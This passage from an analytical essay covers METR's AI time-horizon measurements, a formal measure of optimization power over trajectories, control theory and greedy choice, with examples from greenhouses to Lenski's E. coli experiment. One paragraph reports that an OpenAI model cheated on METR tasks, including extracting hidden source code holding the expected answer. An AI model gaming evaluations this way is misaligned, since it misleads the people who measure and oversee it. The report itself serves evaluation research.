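The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish in an afternoon a task that would take a person 12 hours.

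METR's measure also doesn't capture the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this standard, much of the Bun translation consisted of short tasks, despite its size.

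The time horizon also differs from the planning horizon, since it doesn't measure how far ahead a system's goals reach.

### The measurements so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the leading models' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) revised the test and increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

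| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

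In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a value of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the estimates for individual models. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old ones. It fell partly because the estimate for GPT-4 went down and partly because the estimate for GPT-5 went up by 55%. For models released since 2024, switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time from 109 days to 89.

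### Why the newest values are so uncertain

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of those. Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its time horizon depends on the few long ones. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

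The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up or got the task wrong. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling times change less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends mostly on how one scores cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

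| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The usual rule probably comes closest to what most readers want to know, but it can underrate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly.

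Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

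### Why length makes a task hard

If a task consists of n steps, every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length at which success and failure are equally likely is:

steps at even odds = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If any uncorrected error ruins a task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the length rises to about 693 steps. The second system would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can carry through tasks ten times as long. A system that makes errors on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them also reaches about 693 steps. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

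Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

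Reliability also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. One mistake can therefore make the next more likely, so the steps of a real task are not always independent.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

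The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's data. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then falls with length in the same way that a discounted reward loses weight with delay:

probability of success = 2^(−t ÷ T)

This would make it easy to calculate the time horizon at any success rate. For example, the 80% time horizon would be about 0.32 (log₂ 1.25) times the 50% time horizon.

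The measured ratios are lower. On the original set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.09. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for two earlier models, which are 92 and 20 minutes for o3 (a ratio of 0.22) and 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5 (0.18).

Given the 80% time horizons, Ord's model implies 50% time horizons of 62 minutes for o3 and 78 minutes for GPT-5, both within METR's confidence intervals. For Opus 4.5 it implies 84 minutes, which is below METR's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The 80% time horizons are also uncertain, so the result for Opus 4.5 alone isn't conclusive, but Ord's model gives a lower 50% time horizon than METR's estimate for all three systems.

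In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Squaring 46% gives 21%. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, while squaring 23% gives 5%.

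Differences between tasks could explain the pattern. Suppose a model's success rate falls to 50% at 30 minutes for half of all tasks and at 16 hours for the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Over the whole set, the success rate is 80% at about 21 minutes and 50% at about 111 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, while the easy ones keep the average from dropping much below 50% for several hours.

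METR's data show large differences between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore depends at least as much on which tasks METR chose as on chance during a run.

More varied failure rates give lower ratios. If they follow the exponential distribution that Fedus and colleagues used for unknown risks, the ratio is 0.25. A gamma distribution, which allows more variation, gives 0.09 only if its standard deviation is about twice its mean, which is a lot but not implausible for a set that mixes one-line fixes with research problems. Mistakes that cause further mistakes can't explain the low ratios, because they make success fall faster on long tasks, which raises the ratio.

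The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty in the range that matters here. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The 80% time horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 all lie in this range, where a small change in success rate can move the 80% point by many minutes. I would therefore treat the ratio of 0.09 as good evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but not as a precise measurement.

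The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. Ord's model would put the 99% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through the 50% and 80% points, puts it at seven seconds. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

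### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these tasks are too unrealistic to show whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

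Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than extrapolations from METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The extrapolations are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long its human testers take. They are new to each project, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

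### Long tasks and distant goals

A high METR time horizon is evidence that a model can carry out many dependent steps towards one result. An agent would need this ability to bring about something years away by its own efforts. But the test supplies the goal, and the score is final when the task ends, so the score, like a training reward, can't show whether the model cares what happens afterwards.

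The tasks also give a model little reason to weigh distant consequences. Kwa and colleagues note that none involve other autonomous agents and that very few punish a single mistake. In the running-total experiment, a model could carry out hundreds of steps without choosing a goal or looking ahead.

Conversely, a short task can involve a very long planning horizon. Someone might ask a model which of two sites is better for storing nuclear waste. A person with the survey results at hand might answer in ten minutes, so METR would class this as a ten-minute task, but a good answer has to account for what groundwater will do over thousands of years. Time horizons alone can't show whether models that become good at long tasks also develop goals for the distant future.

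## Can optimization power be measured over a whole course of events?

A site for nuclear waste is good only if the waste stays sealed for thousands of years. A leak in the year 3000 does harm even if the ground is clean again by 4000, so scoring the state on a single date could miss that harm.

The formula for optimization power can cover whole courses of events if we replace outcomes with trajectories. The default distribution p then gives the probability of every sequence of states in the absence of the optimizer. If a system brings about a trajectory from some set A, its optimization power is:

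OP(A) = −log₂ p(A)

Here p(A) is the probability that events would have taken a course in A anyway.

### Being there, getting there and staying there

A target region can define the set A in several ways. Suppose a gardener wants a greenhouse to be between 18 and 22 degrees and takes ten hourly readings. Success could mean that the temperature is in range at the tenth reading, at one or more readings, or at all ten.

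Suppose that without heating, the greenhouse has an independent 1/2 chance of being in range at each of the night's ten readings. Being in range at the tenth reading is then worth 1 bit. Being in range for at least one reading has a default probability of 1,023/1,024, so achieving that is worth almost 0 bits. Being in range for all ten has a default probability of 1/1,024, so achieving that is worth 10 bits.

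Real temperatures don't jump about like this. Suppose instead that the greenhouse has a 90% chance of staying as it was, in range or out of range, from one reading to the next. The first reading is still fifty-fifty. The default probability of ten readings in range is now 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%:

| Target | Independent readings | Persistent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| In range at the tenth reading | 1 bit | 1 bit |
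| In range at least once | 0.0014 bits | 0.31 bits |
| In range at all ten readings | 10 bits | 2.4 bits |

Persistence makes staying in range easier. It also makes a single visit harder, since a greenhouse that starts out cold tends to remain cold.

Adding a deadline to the target makes the score depend on speed again. Suppose a rarer target has a one in 1,000 chance of being hit by default at each step. Reaching it at the first step is worth 10.0 bits, reaching it by the tenth 6.7 bits, and by the hundredth 3.4 bits. As long as the target remains unlikely, taking twice as long lowers the score by about one bit, which is the same trade-off between time and bits as in Levin's Kt. A machine that freezes a pond in a minute now scores higher than one that takes six hours, because an unaided pond is less likely to freeze within a minute than within six hours.

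### Ranking trajectories

A ranking of states doesn't determine which of two trajectories is better. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that it is easy to see whether a trajectory is moving up the ranking, but comparing the strength of two trajectories usually requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers ways to do without that structure. One can judge the state at a single date, but someone has to choose the date. Averaging over time is impossible because ranks don't show how much better one state is than another. The remaining options include judging a trajectory by its best, worst or median state. Judging by the best state favours a system that reaches a high peak once, while judging by the worst favours one that prevents deterioration. If the goal is a target region, the best-state rule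 requires the system only to enter the region at some point, and the worst-state rule requires it to stay there throughout.

In a comment quoted in the same post, Altair rejects ever adding up scores along a trajectory, because the goodness of later states "totally screens off" that of earlier ones. If an agent values having done something, its memory of the act is part of the final state and can count toward that state's score.

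Formally, we can always turn a fact about the trajectory into a fact about the final state by adding a record of it to the state. If we add a switch to the greenhouse that flips the first time the temperature is in range, the final state shows whether the temperature was in range at least once. But somebody has to install the switch, and there isn't always a usable record otherwise. For example, a patient might suffer through an operation and then get a drug that erases the memory. Anyone who thinks the pain mattered has to rank the trajectory as well as the patient's state the next morning.

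Altair's own measure of change, *relative optimization*, depends only on where a system starts and ends. If a state that scores 2 bits leads to one that scores 3 and then to one that scores 5, the gains of 1 and 2 add up to 3 bits. If the middle state scores 0 bits instead, the changes are −2 and +5, which also add up to 3. The intermediate scores always cancel, so the total is the same even if the system passes through a disastrous state along the way.

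A companion draft, *The optimization toolbox*, adds two refinements. The first, *counterfactual optimization*, subtracts the average change over many possible starting states, so that improvements that would have happened by default don't count. The second plots the score over the whole trajectory. Altair describes a curve that falls for a while and then overtakes one that rose steadily, as happens when someone invests, and suggests that such a dip could indicate an agent that accepts worse states now for better ones later. The dip would be weak evidence by itself, because a fever also makes a patient worse before they recover, and a landslide can hold back a river that later rises higher than before.

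### The smallest departure from the default

So far the score depends only on how improbable success was. It also equals the least by which an optimizer has to change the world's behaviour in order to guarantee success. The usual measure of such a change is *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is the distribution over trajectories with the optimizer at work, then:

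D(q‖p) = sum over all trajectories of q(trajectory) × log₂ [q(trajectory) ÷ p(trajectory)]

If every trajectory that the optimizer produces is eight times as likely as it would have been by default, the divergence is 3 bits.

Now suppose the optimizer guarantees A, so that q gives no probability to trajectories outside it. Let p_A be the default distribution restricted to A, with every probability divided by p(A) so that they add up to 1. Substituting p(A) × p_A for p in the formula gives:

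D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_A) − log₂ p(A)

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log₂ p(A), the optimization power of A. An optimizer achieves this minimum by making the world behave exactly as it does in the default runs that succeed.

The divergence over a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, given what has happened so far. Keeping the greenhouse in range adds 1 bit per reading if the readings are independent. If the temperature persists, keeping it in range adds 1 bit at the first reading and 0.15 bits at each of the other nine.

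The split is quite different if only the tenth reading matters. With a persistent temperature, the optimizer that departs least from the default does very little during the first five readings, which contribute 0.08 bits in total, while the last reading alone contributes 0.47 bits. Because the earlier readings don't count, the optimizer can depart less from the default by waiting to see whether the temperature ends up in range anyway.

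Most real systems depart from the default much further than necessary. A heater that always produces the same sequence of readings diverges from the independent default by 10 bits, whichever sequence it is, even if a fault keeps the greenhouse too hot all night. A system's divergence from the default therefore doesn't show whether it reached its target. Optimization power equals only the minimum divergence needed to reach a given target.

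### Control as a purchase of improbability

Control theorists use the same divergence as a penalty. In Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), an agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. At each step it incurs a penalty for the state it is in, plus the divergence between its chosen probabilities and the "passive dynamics", which is how the system behaves without control. The agent can't give any probability to a transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't simply jump to its goal.

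His simplest example is an agent that can bias a coin. Heads carries a penalty of 1 unit in natural logarithms, or 1.44 bits, and tails carries none. Making the coin land on tails every time would take 1 bit. The agent does better by biasing the coin to 27% heads, which takes only 0.16 bits. Guaranteeing success is optimal only when the penalty for failure is infinite.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, apply the price to whole trajectories. In natural-logarithm units, the lowest total cost an agent can achieve is:

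optimal cost = −ln [sum over all trajectories of p(trajectory) × exp(−total state cost)]

If trajectories in A have zero cost and all others have infinite cost, the sum is p(A), and converting the result to bits gives the optimization power of A.

One of their test problems is moving a tower of blocks. Four blocks are stacked on one of four places in a ring, and after eight steps they must form a tower on the opposite place. By default, each step picks a place at random and moves its top block left, right or not at all. If picking an empty place does nothing, 588 of the 12⁸ equally likely eight-step sequences succeed, or about one in 730,000, which corresponds to 19.5 bits. The optimal controller is equally likely to move the first block left or right. If it takes the most probable action at every step, it spreads the blocks out, one on each place, by the fourth step and then rebuilds the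 tower.

Todorov's framework can also account for time by adding a penalty of c bits for every step until the agent reaches the target. Arriving sooner takes more bits, so the best speed depends on the size of the penalty. If the default probability of arriving is again one in 1,000 per step, solving his equations gives a best policy that arrives at each step with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ × 0.999. The agent then takes about 127 steps on average with a penalty of 0.01 bits per step, about 15 with 0.1 bits, and about 2 with 1 bit. With no penalty, it leaves the default unchanged and takes 1,000 steps on average.

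These results assume that the agent can change the probabilities in any way. A heater can warm the air but can't change the weather, so it may have to depart from the default by more than −log₂ p(A). In the continuous versions of both methods, the agent can push the system only in the directions that random noise also pushes it.

Physicists studying rare events arrived at the same mathematics. Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, show that a random process observed only when something rare happens behaves, over long times, like one under optimal control. According to *Ergodicity and large deviations in physical systems with stochastic dynamics* (2019), the most likely way for the rare event to happen is the way a controller would bring it about while changing the process as little as possible.

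A run that succeeded by luck and a successful run steered by the most economical controller come from the same distribution, so someone looking for optimizers can't tell them apart by examining the details of the run. Evidence of an optimizer has to come from how often runs succeed.

### What is left after the optimizer stops

Suppose the gardener's heater puts the greenhouse in range at the first reading and then breaks down. If the temperature is persistent, the chance of still being in range is 90% after one hour and 82% after two, and it keeps falling towards 50%. The divergence between this greenhouse's state and that of an unheated one falls from 1 bit at the first reading to 0.53 bits after one hour, 0.32 after two and 0.08 after five.

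Once both greenhouses follow the same rules, the difference between their distributions can only shrink or stay the same, by a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. How quickly it shrinks depends on the world. For example, the next tide erases a message written in sand, while one cut in granite can last for millennia.

Over the whole trajectory, though, the divergence remains 1 bit. The steps after the breakdown follow the default, so they neither add to the divergence nor reduce it. The measure for trajectories therefore still includes an intervention whose effects have disappeared.

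The theorem also limits what one action can achieve at any distance in time. Suppose someone chooses one of 1,024 settings on a control panel, and by default the setting would have been random. Any target that this choice guarantees, however far in the future, counts for at most 10 bits. This holds even if the setting starts a powerful AI that transforms the planet, because the planet had a one in 1,024 chance of being transformed by default. The AI's work counts as part of the environment, which is the same whether the setting is chosen or random.

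If nobody would have touched the panel by default, the divergence in the settings is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. So whether a far-reaching act counts as 10 bits or many more depends on what we assume about the panel and where we draw the line between the optimizer and its surroundings.

### Can any trajectory be called a target?

Choosing the target afterwards, which gave 30 coin flips a score of 30 bits, inflates the score even more on long trajectories. An unheated greenhouse can score 1,000 bits with 1,000 independent readings.

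In a third *Draft*, *Detecting optimization*, Altair compares this to the question of why 20 heads in a row suggest a trick coin when every other sequence of 20 flips is just as improbable from a fair coin. They do so because "this coin always lands heads" was a plausible idea beforehand. If we think one coin in 10,000 is like that, 20 heads make the trick coin about 100 times more likely than a fair one. A coin designed to produce a particular jumble of heads and tails would explain that jumble equally well, but such a coin was far too improbable to begin with.

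Altair proposes measuring this prior plausibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the same program length K that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. A target then has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, so a success worth n bits is evidence for an optimizer only to the extent that n exceeds K. If the success is worth 1,000 bits and the target is an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 readings, there is essentially no evidence for an optimizer, because the sequence also takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The target "always in range" might take only 20 bits to describe, which would leave 980 bits of evidence.

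Long trajectories therefore help distinguish real targets from invented ones, because the description of a simple target hardly grows as evidence accumulates. The correction is hard to apply exactly because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general.

### Do long intervals inflate the score?

Suppose a brick holds a door open for a year, and the wind would otherwise have shut the door on half of all days, independently. The brick achieves 365 bits, far more than the block-stacking controller. The score is correct, because the door would be that unlikely to stay open on all 365 days without the brick. But it is high because the same easy task was repeated every day, as with the machine that solves the same easy puzzle again and again. Comparing systems over equal intervals, or giving the bits per day, avoids the misleading comparison.

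A score that depended heavily on how often someone checks would be a more serious problem, but that dependence comes from an unrealistic default in which readings are independent. Under that default, checking the greenhouse every minute instead of every hour would raise the value of staying in range from 10 bits to 541. In a real greenhouse, the temperature at one minute depends on the temperature the minute before. If it persists as in the earlier example and can cross the boundary at any moment, even continuous monitoring raises the score only from 2.37 bits to 2.45. The small increase comes from brief excursions that hourly readings miss.

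### Which default?

That makes the default even more important, and critics have long objected to it. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid optimizes, given that astronomers can predict its path years ahead, and notes that a sufficiently powerful predictor wouldn't have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX. As with Altair's rocket, the score seems to shrink as the observer learns more, in these cases almost to nothing.

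A reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot only once in 2,048 times, tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization, even for an observer who is certain that the robot will succeed. The score depends on the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot, so it rises as the observer becomes surer that the room would have stayed messy. Someone who distrusts such counterfactuals can run an experiment that starts from the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

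This answers the point about Tesla, because the question becomes what would have happened without Elon Musk, however predictable he was. It works less well for the asteroid, which gets a high score because a crater in that exact place would be very improbable without it. Altair's other test for optimizers, whether the process still reaches its target in different circumstances, handles this case better. A slight nudge early on would make the asteroid miss, because it doesn't correct its course.

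For trajectories, an experimenter also has to know how the states at different times depend on each other. Both greenhouses are in range half the time at every reading, so records of single readings can't distinguish them, yet staying in range all night is worth 10 bits in one and 2.4 in the other. The experimenter has to watch whole nights to see the difference. By default, the temperature would stay in range all night about once in five nights if it is persistent, and once in 1,024 if the readings are independent. No experiment could run long enough to measure this rate for a target worth 60 bits, so the score would depend entirely on a model of the default.

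### Adding a discount

The measure so far either weights every moment in the interval equally or uses only one date. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests scoring the state at each step against the default for that step, then adding up the scores with a discount. The discount gives early success more weight, but the sum ignores the dependence between steps. Even without a discount, ten readings in range add up to 10 bits for both greenhouses, which is four times the correct value for the greenhouse with a persistent temperature.

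A safer method discounts first and measures the improbability afterwards. It gives each reading in range a value, multiplies that value by γ for every hour of delay, and ranks the trajectories by their totals. A trajectory's score is then −log₂ of the default probability of a total at least as high as its own.

Suppose the readings on two nights are independent. On one night, the greenhouse is in range for the first five readings and out of range for the last five, and on the other the order is reversed. Without discounting, both nights score 0.68 bits, because it is common for five or more readings to be in range. With γ = 0.5, the night that starts in range scores 5 bits and the other scores 0.04 bits.

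The discount here helps define success and need not match the discount factor of the system being measured. A far-sighted gardener and a short-sighted one who produce the same night get the same score. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also objects that once we assign values to moments and add them up, we are back to maximizing reward, which casts doubt on the point of a measure based on rankings alone. This objection to discounted versions is fair, but the simple targets of reaching a region or staying in it don't need such values.

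Todorov found that his equations are linear for every standard way of adding up costs over time except discounting. When costs are discounted, the optimal cost is no longer the logarithm of an average over default trajectories, so the identity with optimization power no longer holds.

The identity still holds if γ is the chance that the process continues for another step. The target can then be to stay in range until the process ends. Staying in range forever would be worth infinitely many bits in either greenhouse. With γ = 0.9, or ten readings on average, staying in range to the end is worth 3.5 bits if the readings are independent and 1.9 if the temperature persists. Both figures are lower than for exactly ten readings, because many runs end early and an unheated greenhouse often stays in range throughout a short run.

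## Can short-sighted steps add up to a long-range result?

A thermostat can keep a greenhouse within a temperature range all winter without using forecasts. It continually compares the current temperature with a set value and switches the heater on or off. This kind of rule is *greedy*, meaning it always picks the step that scores best right now. Whether greedy steps lead to a distant goal depends mostly on what the score measures.

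### Greedy choice with a value function

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the highest expected discounted return an agent can get from that state onwards. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, relates it to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = maximum over actions of [reward now + γ × expected V(next state)]

The best course from any state consists of a first action followed by the best course from wherever that action leads. An agent that uses V as its evaluation function can therefore act optimally by always picking the action with the highest sum in the brackets.

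In the earlier choice between 1 now and 10 after 20 steps, with γ = 0.9, an agent that waits one step reaches a state where the 10 is 19 steps away. That state has a value of 10 × 0.9¹⁹ = 1.35. The agent compares 1 with 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.22 and waits. If we delete the value term, the same agent takes the 1.

The foresight here is in V, which a person or an algorithm has to work out beforehand. Q-learning can do this with one-step updates. Each update moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the example, the agent has to go through the wait about 20 times before the reward of 10 affects its estimate for the first choice. People can also supply the estimates. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents only on immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later.

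Greedy choice is less reliable when the values are only approximate. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the agent can still lose up to 2γε/(1−γ) compared with the best policy. At γ = 0.99, this is 198ε.

### A walker and a wall

Suppose a walker on a square grid earns a reward for each step equal to how much closer the step brings it to a goal. It considers only the next step, and it stands still if no step would bring it closer. If nothing is in the way, the walker reaches a goal 10 squares to the east in 10 steps, and it would also reach a goal 10,000 squares away.

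Now put a wall across the fifth column, seven squares long and centred on the walker's row. If we measure distance in a straight line, the walker goes four squares east and stops, because every free step takes it further away. If we measure distance along the shortest open route, it walks around the wall and arrives after 18 steps:

| Position | Straight-line distance | Distance around the wall |
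|---|---|---|
| In front of the wall | 6 | 14 |
| One step north | 6.08 | 13 |
| One step back | 7 | 15 |

The walker follows the same rule in both cases. Only the distances differ, and the second set takes much more work to produce. One way to produce it is to mark the goal 0, mark every free square next to it 1, mark their unmarked free neighbours 2, and continue until every reachable square has a number. This finds a way around the wall from every starting square before the walker sets off. If someone then moves the wall without updating the numbers, the walker may get stuck again.

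### Rewards for progress

Adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong even without a wall. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. It uses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state:

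extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a long trajectory, with the usual discounting, the sum of these extra rewards adds and subtracts every later state's potential once, leaving only −Φ(first state). Every policy therefore gets the same extra total from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle loses as much extra reward on the way out as they gain on the way back. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

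The theorem applies to agents that maximize the whole return. At γ = 0, the extra reward is −Φ(current state), which is the same for every action and so can't guide a fully myopic agent. Our greedy walker is guided only by undiscounted differences in distance, and it follows them even into a dead end. A far-sighted walker with a large reward for arriving would still find its way around the wall, because straight-line shaping adds the same total to every route. A good potential can help such an agent learn faster.

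### Selection without foresight

Natural selection favors a mutation if its carriers reproduce more now, regardless of what the mutation might make possible a thousand generations later. Selection can still build an eye because the early stages are already useful. A patch of light-sensitive cells distinguishes day from night, a patch in a pit also shows where the light comes from, and a pit with a narrower opening gives a rough image.

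An experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 shows what happens when the early stages aren't reliably useful. He started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask, which contains a little glucose and about 12 times as much citrate. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell.

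After about 31,000 generations, one population contained bacteria that could use citrate weakly. By generation 33,000, their descendants used it well and dominated the flask, and the population had grown several-fold. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the first step to a duplicated stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.

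The researchers had frozen samples during the experiment, so they could restart evolution from different points. Of the 270 clones they restarted, 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain. Ancestry also mattered. In the branch that had produced citrate users in the original experiment, 8 of 37 clones did so again, compared with 4 of 152 in two branches that lived alongside it.

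Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, measured what the first step was worth at different times. They activated the transporter gene in clones from various generations and let the altered bacteria compete with otherwise matching ones:

| Clones tested | Effect on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0 to +3.3% |
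| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2 to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3 to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4 to +3.4% |

The first step in citrate use probably helped slightly early on, but other mutations improved growth on glucose much more, and their carriers would have driven the first citrate users extinct. Some of the mutations that spread then made that step harmful, until later mutations removed the harm. By generation 29,000, the easy gains on glucose had run out, so the step's 2.4% advantage was among the largest available.

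According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate that others in the flask released. This adaptation had nothing to do with citrate, but it appears to have changed their metabolism in a way that made citrate useful. None of the other 11 populations had evolved to feed on citrate after more than 60,000 generations.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about chance in evolution. Other experiments have produced citrate-eating *E. coli* within eight weeks by starving the cells while citrate was available. Minnich and Hovde's group obtained one of these results, and in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) they object to treating the long delay in Lenski's experiment as evidence that the trait depended on historical accidents. Leon and colleagues explain the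 difference convincingly. Even a weak ability to use citrate is a large advantage to a starving cell, whatever other mutations it carries. Earlier accidents mattered in Lenski's flasks because the first step there raised or lowered fitness by only a few percent.

### When is greedy choice good enough?

For some problems, greedy choice gives the best possible result. For example, a planner can connect a group of towns with as little cable as possible by repeatedly adding the shortest link that doesn't close a loop.

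Many other problems are *submodular*, meaning they have diminishing returns: an option adds less the more one has already chosen. Suppose a county can afford k fire stations and wants as many villages as possible within reach of one. A greedy planner always builds the station that adds the most villages. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum possible number of villages.

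The proof is short. Suppose the planner is currently G villages short of the best plan. Adding all k stations of the best plan would close the gap, so at least one of them would add G/k villages or more by itself. The planner's next choice adds at least as many. Each new station therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, and after k stations:

remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × maximum < maximum ÷ e

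For two stations, the guarantee is 75%. Suppose stations B and C would each reach five villages, with no overlap, and station A would reach three of B's villages and three of C's. The greedy planner builds A first, because it reaches six villages, and then builds B or C, which adds two more. The total is eight, or 80% of the ten villages that B and C would have reached together.

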